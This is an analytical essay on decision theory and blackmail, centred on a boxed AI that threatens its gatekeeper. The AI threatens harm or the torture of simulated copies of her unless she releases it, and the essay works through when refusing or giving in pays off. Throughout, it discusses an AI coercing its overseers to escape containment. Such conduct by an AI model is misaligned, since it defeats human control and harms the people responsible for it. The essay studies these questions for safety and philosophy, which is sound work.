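Writers on functional decision theory have worked out several cases of this kind. In Yudkowsky and Soares's "mechanical blackmail" problem, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts people perfectly and runs the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay. The victim then receives a letter saying that the program is running.

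Followers of CDT and EDT pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows they reason like this, so she can safely target them. Followers of either theory would have paid beforehand for a binding commitment to refuse. A follower of FDT refuses without such a commitment, reasoning that a blackmailer who foresaw the refusal would never have run the program.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. Refusers then lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000, so a follower of FDT refuses even after she receives the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay. The threatened loss is a thousand times the demand, so refusal is worthwhile only against an almost perfect predictor. The blackmailer stands to gain $1,000 and lose $1,000,000, so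 the scheme is profitable only if the victim is more than 99.9% likely to give in.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an earlier version with less lopsided stakes in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An AI trades on the stock market, and a researcher has obtained its source code. The researcher can deploy a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI wires $100 million within a day. They assume a perfect predictor, but with these sums refusing would be the better policy against anyone more than 60% accurate. They point out that CDT recommends paying once the virus is in place, but also recommends building AIs that would refuse.

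A follower of CDT will commit herself to a policy only before the predictor has studied her, as in counterfactual mugging. In the "retro blackmail" problem, the researcher already has the AI's original code when the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay. If the AI follows CDT, it reasons that the researcher is studying a copy whose choices it can't affect. If the copy would rewrite itself, the researcher won't release the virus, and the AI doesn't need to rewrite itself. If the copy wouldn't, the researcher will release the virus whatever the AI does, and the AI will want to be free to pay. So the AI chooses not to rewrite itself, and if it is sure that the copy would make the same choice, it would pay as much as $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

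In "XOR blackmail", a homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then writes to ask her for $1,000, but only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't. The predictor explains all this in the letter and makes no threat.

A follower of EDT pays because, given that she has the letter, paying means she has no termites, which is much better news than an infestation. A follower of CDT refuses because paying can't change whether her house is infested. A follower of FDT refuses because a different decision procedure would have changed when she got letters, but not whether she had termites.

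In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the problem, a trading AI faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the message asks for $100 million. An AI that pays will get the message whenever there is no scandal, so on average it loses 0.004 × 150 + 0.996 × 100 = $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an AI that refuses. A boxed AI could try the same trick on a gatekeeper who follows EDT by linking its message to a disaster that it has discovered but can't influence. She would be safe from the trick under policy evaluation, and also under act evaluation if she considered only what her act would cause.

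### An AI that threatens everyone

The case for refusing large threats depends on the AI choosing whom to threaten by predicting how they will respond. Suppose a share r of AIs threaten every gatekeeper and always follow through, while the others predict perfectly. A gatekeeper who always refuses then loses 2,000r on average, and one who always gives in loses 890, so refusing is better only if r is below 44.5%. For a threat of 10,000, the limit is 8.9%. If the predicting AIs are only 90% accurate, the limit for the original threat drops to about 35%.

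An AI might threaten everyone because it judges people poorly, but it could also do so deliberately. One reader in the 2010 discussion pointed out that a blackmailer can commit to ignoring any commitment the victim has made. If gatekeepers know that the threats will come regardless, a policy of refusing no longer prevents them.

A gatekeeper can also be unlucky with an AI that does predict. If it is 90% accurate, it threatens one refuser in ten, who then loses 2,000 when she could have given in and lost 890, although she had the better rule. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should still refuse once threatened. With these losses, refusing is the better rule to choose in advance if the AI threatens refusers less than 44.5% as often as it threatens people who give in.

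### Who commits first

If the AI commits itself before the gatekeeper has settled on a rule, and she learns before the conversation that it is bound to threaten her and follow through, she does best to give in, even under policy evaluation, because she will lose 2,000 by refusing and 890 by giving in. If the AI first learns that she has committed to refusing, it does best to make no threat. If each commits without knowing what the other has done, the AI makes the threat, she refuses, and it does the harm.

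The order of commitments also matters with more players. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) analyzes a three-player game in which one player can threaten another into obedience. The threat fails if the third player can commit before either of them.

In the 2010 discussion, Dai asked how an AI could benefit from committing first. Its commitment would affect the gatekeeper only if she believed in it, and Dai asked why a person, or another AI, would bother to verify an opponent's commitment when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't make one. The gatekeeper could refuse to read the AI's proof that it had bound itself. Someone replied that the AI might already have committed to carrying out its threat against anyone who refused to look. Dai answered that the gatekeeper would need some reason to believe this rather than the opposite, and it was hard to see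 how she could get one without looking.

A human gatekeeper seems to be in a good position here. She probably couldn't follow the proof even if she read it, or tell whether the AI had hidden a flaw in it, but the AI can predict her. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that against an accurate predictor, a follower of FDT gets the benefits of a public commitment without making one, because her way of deciding is already visible, and that this works better the more accurate the predictor is. The gatekeeper is therefore better off with an AI that is good at reading people if she really would refuse, but such an AI will also detect if she only thinks she would.

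Two AIs might be able to verify each other's commitments more easily. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, early writers on AI safety often imagined AIs checking each other's source code, or letting a trusted third party do it. If AIs can do this, each has a reason to commit early.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. They threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. In a game of chicken between two such agents, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins. Each therefore wants to commit as soon as possible, before thinking carefully about what to commit to, and sometimes both throw out their wheels. Which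 agent counts as first depends on what each knew about the other when it committed, so an agent can lose to one it hasn't met yet.

Kokotajlo compares adopting an updateless decision theory to making many commitments at once. To the objection that people seldom make serious threats or fight damaging battles over them, Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its code, and might have less to fear from retaliation. But Kokotajlo wasn't certain that the problem was a big one. Some years earlier, Kokotajlo had resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that there had been no way to make the resolution binding.

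Binding commitments could make AIs more trustworthy, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that they would also help extortionists. Ransomware, for example, would be more effective if victims could be sure of getting their data back when they paid. The paper also notes that an AI's commitments may be credible only to the extent that people can't intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more decisions to AIs. Similarly, a laboratory could make its gatekeeper's refusal completely credible by removing the release switch, but then nobody could release a safe AI either.

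### Telling threats from offers

Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AIs both commit to punishing bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its limit. These are standard formulas for dividing the gains from a deal, and they can give different splits. When the AIs meet years later, one makes a demand that it considers fair and the other considers bullying, and they end up at war.

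The gatekeeper has to make a similar distinction, because she wants to discourage threats without losing useful offers, such as a medical discovery in exchange for some harmless favour. One reader in the 2010 discussion thought the right rule was obviously to ignore blackmail and respond to trades that benefit both sides, but didn't know how to derive this from timeless or updateless decision theory.

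In another discussion on the site, a reader proposed that you are being blackmailed if someone has made you worse off than you would have been by default, and giving them what they want is now your best short-term option. The default is hard to define. An obvious candidate is what would have happened if the other party had never contacted you.

Suppose the AI has designed a vaccine and will hand it over only if the gatekeeper lets it out. If nobody expected a vaccine, this is an offer. If the laboratory built the AI to design vaccines, and it would have handed this one over as usual had it not seen a chance to bargain, it is holding the vaccine to ransom. The gatekeeper would read the same message and have the same choice in either case. Telling the cases apart also requires imagining that the AI never sent the message, and how to reason about a procedure giving a different answer is an unsolved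 problem in FDT.

Another reader suggested looking at the AI's motives. Suppose it is torturing a billion beings and offers to stop permanently in return for something. If it started the torture to make this demand, the gatekeeper should refuse, because an AI that expected a refusal wouldn't have started. An AI that started because it enjoys torture would have done so anyway, and both sides can gain from a deal. But if gatekeepers make deals in the second case, every blackmailer has a reason to pretend to enjoy torture.

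The gatekeeper doesn't have to define either word if she evaluates policies. She can ask how often she would receive a certain kind of message if the AI expected her to agree to it, and whether that would leave her better off. She will probably get more offers if she accepts fair trades, and more demands if she gives in to them. But to answer properly, she needs to know how strongly the AI reacts to her policy.

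### Evidence from hostage policy

Governments have faced this problem for decades with terrorists who take their citizens hostage. The United States and Britain have long-standing policies against making concessions, while several other European countries are known to make them.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They modeled kidnappings as random events whose average rate can shift at particular times. For 2001 to 2013, they estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimates were 26% to 57%.

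*Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), an article for the researchers' university, reports that they identified eight countries, mostly in Europe, known to make concessions. Sandler said that each hostage freed through a concession leads to about one more kidnapping. But he didn't think that refusing concessions kept Americans safe. Americans had suffered the most kidnappings of any nationality since 2001, with 84 victims, and Sandler expected them to remain the main target whatever their government did.

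New America, a policy institute in Washington, reached a different view in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), which found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. Its database, compiled from public sources, covers 1,185 Westerners from 32 countries whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. The United States had the most hostages, with 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and Britain with 137. New America thought that instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen explained most kidnappings.

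They did find that the hostages' fates differed widely by nationality. Among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from EU countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Americans made up about a fifth of the Western hostages in the database but almost half of the 90 whose captors murdered them. The authors attributed this partly to America's prominence in the world and partly to its refusal to make concessions.

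New America's totals are weak evidence about deterrence. A country with many citizens in war zones will have more of them kidnapped whatever its policy, so the totals can't show how many Americans would have been taken if their government had paid. Brandt and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of concessions directly, but their estimate depends on how well their model separates that effect from everything else that changed over the same years.

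The policy calculation needs both pieces of research. Brandt and colleagues estimated how many more people become hostages when governments make concessions, while New America's figures on releases show how much worse hostages fare when governments refuse. If a country refuses concessions and 100 of its citizens are taken hostage, 75 would not go free at the 25% release rate for Americans held by jihadists. If the country made concessions, kidnappers might take 187 hostages, on the highest of Brandt and colleagues' estimates. If 81% of them went free, about 36 would not. So on these figures, more hostages die or remain captive when the government refuses, even though refusing prevents many kidnappings.

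This calculation is very rough because it mixes two sets of data, treats the whole difference in releases as a result of policy, and leaves out what the kidnappers do with the money. But it shows that refusal can deter some threats without deterring enough of them to be the better rule. If concessions lead to 87% more kidnappings, then countries that refuse suffer about 53% as many as they would if they paid. Against a threat of 2,000, refusal is the better rule only if the AI threatens refusers less than 44.5% as often as it threatens people who give in, so 53% would be too high.

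Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives some reasons why the policy might be a weak deterrent. Kidnappers may not know about the policy or may not believe it. The United States has itself broken it, by secretly selling arms to Iran in return for help in freeing hostages in Lebanon. An AI that could predict its gatekeeper accurately would know whether the gatekeeper would give in. But kidnappers may also not care about the policy, because they want publicity or want to use the hostages as shields against attack. If a boxed AI similarly had some use for a threat besides getting out, knowing that the gatekeeper would refuse might not stop it.

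Jenkins thinks what happens to the kidnappers matters most. Kidnappings decline where the authorities catch and punish the kidnappers and destroy their organizations. That response is closer to pressing the reset button than to refusing a ransom. The evidence on this is mixed too. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attributed to the dominance of religious fundamentalists, who were harder to deter.

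*Negotiating with Terrorists* (Arin, Feess and colleagues, 2019) found that the effect of concessions depends on how common they are. The study covered 1,435 hostage events with clear demands in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005, and compared the share that ended in successful negotiation with the number of terrorist events that followed. Moderate rates of negotiation increased later terrorism, while rates above around 20% tended to reduce it. Similarly, the gatekeeper who gives in to 15% of threats does badly because she gives in often enough to attract threats but still suffers the harm most of the time.

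## Threats to simulate the gatekeeper

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong posted a short story on LessWrong about a gatekeeper, Dave, who has refused to release a boxed AI. The AI threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each one for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. It will start every copy in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and reproduce everything he has experienced since, and it will torture only the copies who decide not to release it. It then asks, "How certain are you, Dave, that you're really outside the box right now?" Unlike a government deciding whether to pay a ransom, Dave can't be sure that he isn't one of the hostages.

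Unless the AI is lying, millions of people are reading that question, and all but one of them are inside the box. They all remember the same childhood and the same walk to the terminal, so Dave can't tell which of them he is by looking around the room. This is an extreme case of self-locating uncertainty, in which Dave may know everything about what the world contains and still not know which person in it he is.

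Taken literally, the AI's threat to Dave means that it will make the copies only after he refuses. In other versions, the AI has already made them, and most of the calculations below assume this. In Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation*, for example, the AI has created a trillion simulated beings. It promises endless euphoria to those who open the box and endless torment to those who don't.

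### Dr. Evil

Armstrong's case has a precursor in philosophy. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga imagines that Dr. Evil, in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's exactly, so both are reading the message. It says that the Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

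Elga thinks Dr. Evil should surrender. Dr. Evil is sure that two people are in his current state of mind, so he ought to be unsure which of them he is, and his plans aren't worth the risk of torture.

Elga uses the idea of a centered world to work out how unsure Dr. Evil should be. A centered world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it, so it specifies who and when one is as well as what the world is like. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals couldn't tell their situations apart. Elga's principle of indifference is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence, or degree of belief. So Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil.

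Without the restriction to a single possible world, you would have to take the idea that you are a brain in a vat as seriously as the idea that you aren't, which Elga calls absurd. Because of the restriction, a gatekeeper who merely imagines that an AI might have copied her can still think this very unlikely. She has to divide her credence equally only among people she is confident exist.

Dr. Evil can trust his memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, but they don't tell him whether he is the person it happened to. Elga argues this by analogy with O'Leary, who spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first time. When he wakes at one, he remembers no earlier awakening, but he shouldn't conclude that it is one o'clock, because he would remember none at two either.

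### The coin-toss argument

This makes it plausible that Dr. Evil should be unsure, but it doesn't show that he should be exactly 50% sure. Elga argues for that separately. In his example, researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps, and Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. Al knew the whole plan beforehand. When he wakes, he should have some credence *a* that he is Al.

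Suppose the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They duplicate Al however it lands, so the result is independent of whether he is Al or the duplicate. When he wakes, his credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al should be 0.1*a*, and his credence that it landed tails and he is the duplicate should be 0.9(1 − *a*).

In the last version, the researchers wake Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, and they leave the other in a coma. Elga holds that whoever wakes should still give heads a credence of 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin. Al knew that somebody would wake up in this state whichever way it landed. If the man who wakes trusted his memories of being Al, he would announce with relief that he had made it, but the duplicate would do the same.

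Only two possibilities remain once he is awake, so

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1

This is true only if *a* is one half. Elga then extends the argument to any pair of similar centered worlds.

### How the act and the plan come apart

Dr. Evil could have decided before the message arrived to ignore it. That was his best plan, because he knew who he was, knew that nobody could attack his battlestation, and didn't care what happened to any duplicates. But if Elga is right, his best act once he reads the message is to surrender.

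The same thing happens to a gatekeeper who cares only about herself. With the figures used for other threats, she would lose 2,000 if tortured, and 890 if she released the AI and is really outside the box. A copy loses nothing by agreeing to release it. If the AI has made N copies, her credence that she is one of them should be N/(N + 1).

| Copies | Credence that she is a copy | Expected loss if she refuses | Expected loss if she agrees |
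|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 890 |
| 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 445 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | about 2,000 | 0.0009 |

The top row shows her view before the conversation, when she knows who she is. The other two rows show the act she should prefer after reading the threat. With a million copies, the AI hardly needs to threaten torture, because any harm worse than 0.0009 would be enough. One LessWrong reader argued that Dave could safely refuse, because he can't release anything if he is inside the box. But a copy's answer still decides whether the AI tortures it.

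The gatekeeper's plan to refuse can conflict with her choice when threatened even if the AI doesn't predict her and she reasons without error. When she makes the plan, caring about herself means caring about the person outside the simulation, but when she reads the threat, it means caring about whoever is reading, who is probably a simulated copy. If she had committed to refusing before the AI copied her, the copies would have inherited that commitment and suffered for it.

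Some people would reject the top row because they think a perfect copy would continue a person's stream of consciousness as well as her own body does. On this view, she has as much reason to worry about waking up in the box as about waking up tomorrow. A gatekeeper who believes this should take the copies into account from the start, and her plan need not conflict with her act.

### A gatekeeper who cares about everyone

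Armstrong later looked for a way to choose in such cases without assigning probabilities to who one is. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011), he tries to find the right decision directly from agents' beliefs about how their decisions are linked. He shows that the right decision can depend on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic towards one another.

A gatekeeper might care equally about everybody, copies included, and think there is a 90% chance that the AI is unsafe. If an unsafe AI would kill all eight billion people on Earth, releasing this one would cause an expected 7.2 billion deaths, ignoring what a safe AI might do for the world. If the AI threatens to torture one copy for a thousand years, she should refuse unless she thinks that torture is worse than 7.2 billion deaths. With a million copies, she should refuse unless she thinks each copy's torture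 is worse than 7,200 deaths, or about seven deaths for every year of torture, and some people would think so. With Vice's trillion, she should refuse unless she thinks torturing 139 copies for a thousand years each is worse than one death, so hardly anyone who counted the copies as people could refuse.

These figures leave out people who would otherwise be born later and anything a free AI might do to copies it made after its release. Counting either would give her more reason to refuse.

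Under policy evaluation, the gatekeeper doesn't need to ask whether she is a copy. If every copy will answer as she does, she compares a million tortures from refusing with 7.2 billion expected deaths from releasing. A follower of CDT who is certain that she is outside the box refuses, because each copy's fate depends on its own answer and she can't affect that. But if she accepts Elga's principle, she thinks she is a million times as likely to be a copy as to be outside. Refusing would cause one torture if she is a copy, and releasing would cause the 7.2 billion expected deaths if she isn't. Weighting these harms by the odds gives the same ratio as a million tortures to 7.2 billion deaths, so the two methods agree for a gatekeeper who is uncertain in this way.

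*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies more generally which theories of self-locating belief would lead a follower of CDT to choose the policy that is best in advance. For example, a person who thinks she may be in the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to pay in counterfactual mugging.

A gatekeeper can't dismiss the threat Armstrong describes just by ignoring the question of whether she is a copy. If the AI will make the copies whatever her rule is, and she thinks their suffering would be worse than the results of release, she should give in under policy evaluation too. To justify refusing, she must either give enough weight to the effects of release on the outside world or expect her rule to influence whether the AI makes the copies.

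Suppose the gatekeeper thinks a thousand years of torture is as bad as 100,000 deaths. Torturing a million copies would then be as bad as 100 billion deaths, and by the same calculation as for other threats, refusing is the better rule only if the AI predicts her with more than about 93% accuracy. An AI that can copy her perfectly should be much more accurate than this, because it can run one copy, deliver the threat and see what she does. Yudkowsky's policy of always pressing reset relies on such an AI finding out that the threat would fail. Vice suggests that a policy of rigorously ignoring certain kinds of blackmail may be the best available defence, but this too works only on an AI that checks before it makes the threat.

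### Torture whatever they answer

One reader of Armstrong's post proposed a nastier version that doesn't require the AI to know anything about the gatekeeper. The AI threatens that if she refuses, it will create several million simulated beings, have each of them decide whether to release a similar AI, and torture them all whatever they decide. The beings need not resemble her at all, and the reader suggested imagining them as Ewoks.

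Suppose you face this threat and refuse. Either you are the real gatekeeper and have just refused, or you are simulated and exist only because the real gatekeeper refused. In both cases the AI creates millions of simulated beings, so you are almost certainly one of them. If you agree, the real gatekeeper may have agreed too, in which case there are no simulated beings and you are the real gatekeeper.

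A follower of EDT who cares only about herself may therefore release the AI, because refusing would be evidence that she is a simulation who will be tortured. A selfish follower of CDT refuses, because she can't prevent her own torture if she is simulated, and refusing doesn't harm her if she is outside. If a follower of CDT who cares about everyone is outside, her refusal will cause millions of beings to suffer, so she compares their suffering with the harm of release, as before.

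Followers of TDT and FDT treat another being's answer as depending on theirs only if both answers come from the same reasoning, and an Ewok's presumably doesn't come from theirs. Without that link, they have no more reason than a follower of CDT to treat a refusal as settling who they are. A follower of FDT or UDT also asks whether a rule of refusing would have stopped the AI from making the threat.

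Even for EDT, the argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose that half of all beings in this position give in, each deciding independently, and that the AI simulates a million of them if the person outside refuses. You might start with equal credence in a world where the person outside gives in and a world where she refuses. Everyone in the first world gives in, as do about half of those in the second, so giving in should leave you two-thirds sure that you are the person outside. With the earlier losses of 2,000 and 890, you would expect to lose about 1,260 by giving in and 2,000 by refusing.

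But you might give more credence to the second world because it contains a million times as many people you could be. You would then have only about two chances in a million of being the person outside, whatever you answered. Refusing would be slightly better, since it would save you the 890 if you were her. Elga's principle doesn't settle which way to count, because it covers only individuals in the same world. In the literature on self-location, the first way is roughly the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the second the self-indication assumption (SIA). On either way of counting, if the simulated beings were certain to answer as you do, saying yes would show that you were outside. This variant is therefore much weaker when the AI uses Ewoks.

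### Is indifference justified?

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot a particular probability, but nobody has good reason to put an exact number on the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil also lacks a good reason to put an exact number on the chance that he is Dup. His credence that he is Dup could instead be a range, such as 20% to 80%, and so could his credence that he is Dr. Evil. This treats the two possibilities alike without making either 50% likely.

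Weatherson applies the same idea to the coin. When Al wakes up in the last version of the experiment, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson compares this to a case in which a gambler named Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows his method but nothing about horses. She gives each number on the die a probability of one-sixth. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won the race. She has no precise credence about the race, so she may no longer have one about the die. Al may have no reason to move his credence in heads up or down, but in Weatherson's view that doesn't give him a reason to keep it at exactly 10%.

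Indifference also conflicts with standard probability theory when there are infinitely many copies. If each copy has a serial number and all deserve equal credence, the probability of having any particular number is zero. These probabilities should add up to one, because every copy has some number, but they add up to zero. Weatherson finds this argument against the principle persuasive but not conclusive.

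Having a range of credences instead of a single one may not help a selfish gatekeeper to refuse. With the losses given earlier, she should agree to release the AI if her credence that she is a copy is above about 31%. A range of 40% to 60% is entirely above that threshold. A range of 20% to 80% gives no clear answer, but if she is cautious and picks the option with the better worst case, she still agrees, because her expected loss is at most 712 if she agrees and could be as high as 1,600 if she refuses.

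Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, have a different complaint about the coin-toss argument, which they think is circular. Suppose Al begins 90% sure that he is Al. When he wakes up in the last version, the two remaining possibilities have credences of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1, which are equal, so he should now be 50% sure of heads. His credence in heads stays at 10% only if he began 50% sure that he was Al, which is what Elga set out to prove.

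Elga replied by email that the argument isn't circular if one accepts the claim about the coin as a premise plausible in its own right. Azhar and colleagues agreed, but didn't find the claim plausible in its own right. They still consider it reasonable to divide one's credence equally when there is no reason to favour either possibility. They even agree that Dr. Evil should surrender, provided he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. Their criticism allows a selfish gatekeeper to stay confident that she is outside, but gives her no reason to.

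Schwarz rejects the principle in a blog post, *Indifference*. If knowing that someone has made a brain in a vat with experiences just like yours should make you doubt that you have hands, then a sceptic with enough skill and money can win any argument by making one. Schwarz prefers a rule that bases new credences on the evidence and one's earlier beliefs. On this view, Dr. Evil should be unimpressed unless he was already a sceptic. A gatekeeper who follows Schwarz can keep the beliefs she had before the conversation, and her act will match her plan. But her copies, reasoning in the same way, will be just as confident, though they will be wrong.

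### How much a text terminal reveals

Several readers in the 2010 discussion doubted that an AI could learn enough from typed conversation to copy anyone. One compared it to compressing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. Others doubted that a boxed computer could be powerful enough to run millions of human minds.

The AI could respond by inventing people. Someone inside the box with invented memories of a childhood and a laboratory job couldn't check them against the real gatekeeper's. But Elga's argument doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that Dr. Evil's memories accurately record somebody's life. The real gatekeeper remembers things she never typed, so the invented people would be distinguishable from her, and Elga's principle wouldn't require her to treat their situations as being as likely as her own.

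Doubt about the AI's abilities gives the gatekeeper some protection. If the losses are the same as before and she still gives enough credence to her ordinary view of the world, a selfish gatekeeper should refuse when she thinks the chance that the million copies exist is below about 31%. If the AI threatens something a hundred times worse, that threshold falls to about 0.44%. She is safe from ever larger threats only if she finds them less believable as they grow.

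The threat may itself be evidence that the AI is bluffing. One reader pointed out that an AI that could run millions of perfect copies of the gatekeeper could try different arguments on them until it found one that persuaded her. It would need to threaten her only if all those arguments had failed.

### Copies on the other side

Elga was uncomfortable with the conclusion that Dr. Evil should surrender, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance. He could have filled his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state of mind matching his own, and arranged to torture any that surrendered. When he read the message, he would conclude that he was probably one of those brains, and he would refuse. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond by creating thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions. Elga disliked the thought that the fate of the Earth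 might depend on a "brain race".

Weatherson noticed that Elga's principle, taken exactly as written, allows a way out of the race. If Dr. Evil learns that someone has discovered a new element, but not its half-life, he has infinitely many possible values to consider. He gives each exact value a credence of zero, and so gives every complete description of his situation a credence of zero too. All similar centered worlds then have equal credence whatever he believes about who he is, so he can be certain that he is on the moon without violating the principle. Weatherson thinks Elga should adopt a stronger principle that closes this loophole.

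A LessWrong reader proposed a kinder form of the defence for gatekeepers. They should commit themselves, if they ever succeed in building a superintelligent AI, to asking it to simulate their past conversation many times over and reward every copy that refuses to open the box. The boxed AI has only the computing power that fits in its box, while the later one might have a good part of a galaxy at its disposal. (The reward would begin with a surprise party.)

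Suppose the boxed AI has made a million copies of the gatekeeper, and the reward is worth 20 to each friendly copy, a hundredth of the harm torture does to a copy. A selfish gatekeeper then has reason to refuse if there will be more than about 100 million friendly copies. If she thinks suffering matters far more than happiness, it will take many more friendly copies to give her a reason to refuse, and the reader conceded that they would not protect someone who cares only about suffering.

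The gatekeeper also has to believe that the friendly copies will exist. If she thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that they will, and she gives extra credence to worlds with more people in them, her side can compensate by promising a thousand times as many copies. If she doesn't give those worlds extra credence, a larger promise won't help, because she will still be 99.9% sure that there are no friendly copies. The people who build the later AI would also have to devote resources to running the copies after the danger had passed, when keeping the promise could no longer affect what the gatekeeper did.

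## Whether to keep the policy once keeping it hurts

A gatekeeper has sincerely resolved to refuse every threat and reset the AI. The AI predicts people correctly nine times out of ten, but it has misjudged her. It threatens a harm of 2,000 unless she opens the box, and she is sure it will follow through. Her expected loss from releasing it is 890, so she will lose 1,110 more by refusing than by giving in. Nobody will ever hear what she did and she will never face another AI, so she has no reputation to protect. She adopted her policy to deter threats, but this AI has threatened her anyway. Should she still refuse?

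Philosophers have argued over a similar question about nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate so that nobody will attack it. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes the objection that retaliation comes only after deterrence has failed, when it inflicts enormous harm for no useful purpose. According to this objection, no truly moral person who understood this could be prepared to retaliate. The gatekeeper's refusal does serve some purpose, because it keeps a probably dangerous AI in its box, but by her own estimate it will do more harm than good.

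### The case for giving in

Schwarz makes the case with a much smaller demand in *On Functional Decision Theory*, published in 2018 after he had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people react, though not infallible, and you know you will never be in this situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. A follower of FDT refuses, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," and can't see how FDT's reason is relevant to someone who has already received the demand.

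If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a follower of FDT refuses only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. So the case requires an extremely accurate predictor and a very unlucky victim. Schwarz concedes that the case isn't much of an objection by itself, because neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a harsher example, called Bomb. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take, and put the bomb in the left-hand box only if she expected you to take the right-hand one. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right-hand box.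 She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

A follower of FDT takes the left-hand box and burns. She reasons that if her procedure returned "left", the simulation would have returned it too, and the box would be empty. A policy of going left carries one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death, while a policy of going right almost always costs $100. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But she can see the bomb, so she knows what each box will bring. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs says that an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring her should take the one that brings her the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and FDT violates it.

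One reader noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If she saw an empty left-hand box, she would have taken it, so the bomb can only be there because the predictor made a mistake. In that case a follower of UDT takes the right-hand box, like everyone else. The theories disagree only if the simulated person also saw a bomb.

In 2026, another critic added a case in which a predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those it predicts will painfully cut off one of their own legs thirty years after waking. FDT seems to require the people who wake to cut off the leg, even though by then they have been awake for thirty years. It is unclear how much such strange cases can prove. *When to take one box, when to take two* holds that a viable decision theory should work for actual problems with no fantastic elements, and defends CDT on that basis.

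The gatekeeper's situation is more ordinary than Bomb. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't strictly apply to her, because she doesn't know whether the AI is safe, although MacAskill thinks similar principles would cover people who are nearly certain. Act evaluation doesn't need such a principle to favour giving in, because the expected losses are enough. This AI also threatens a tenth of the people who would refuse it, so her bad luck is far more likely than the one in a trillion trillion chance in Bomb.

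### The case for refusing

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that refusing to pay a blackmailer who has already written to you is an odd thing to recommend. Their main defence is that people who decide this way get more of what they want. They also argue that a rational person should never expect new information to leave them worse off. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold, because someone who can't see the million will leave the $1,000 behind and so probably get the million. A gatekeeper who gives in to any threat she reads would likewise be safer if she couldn't read.

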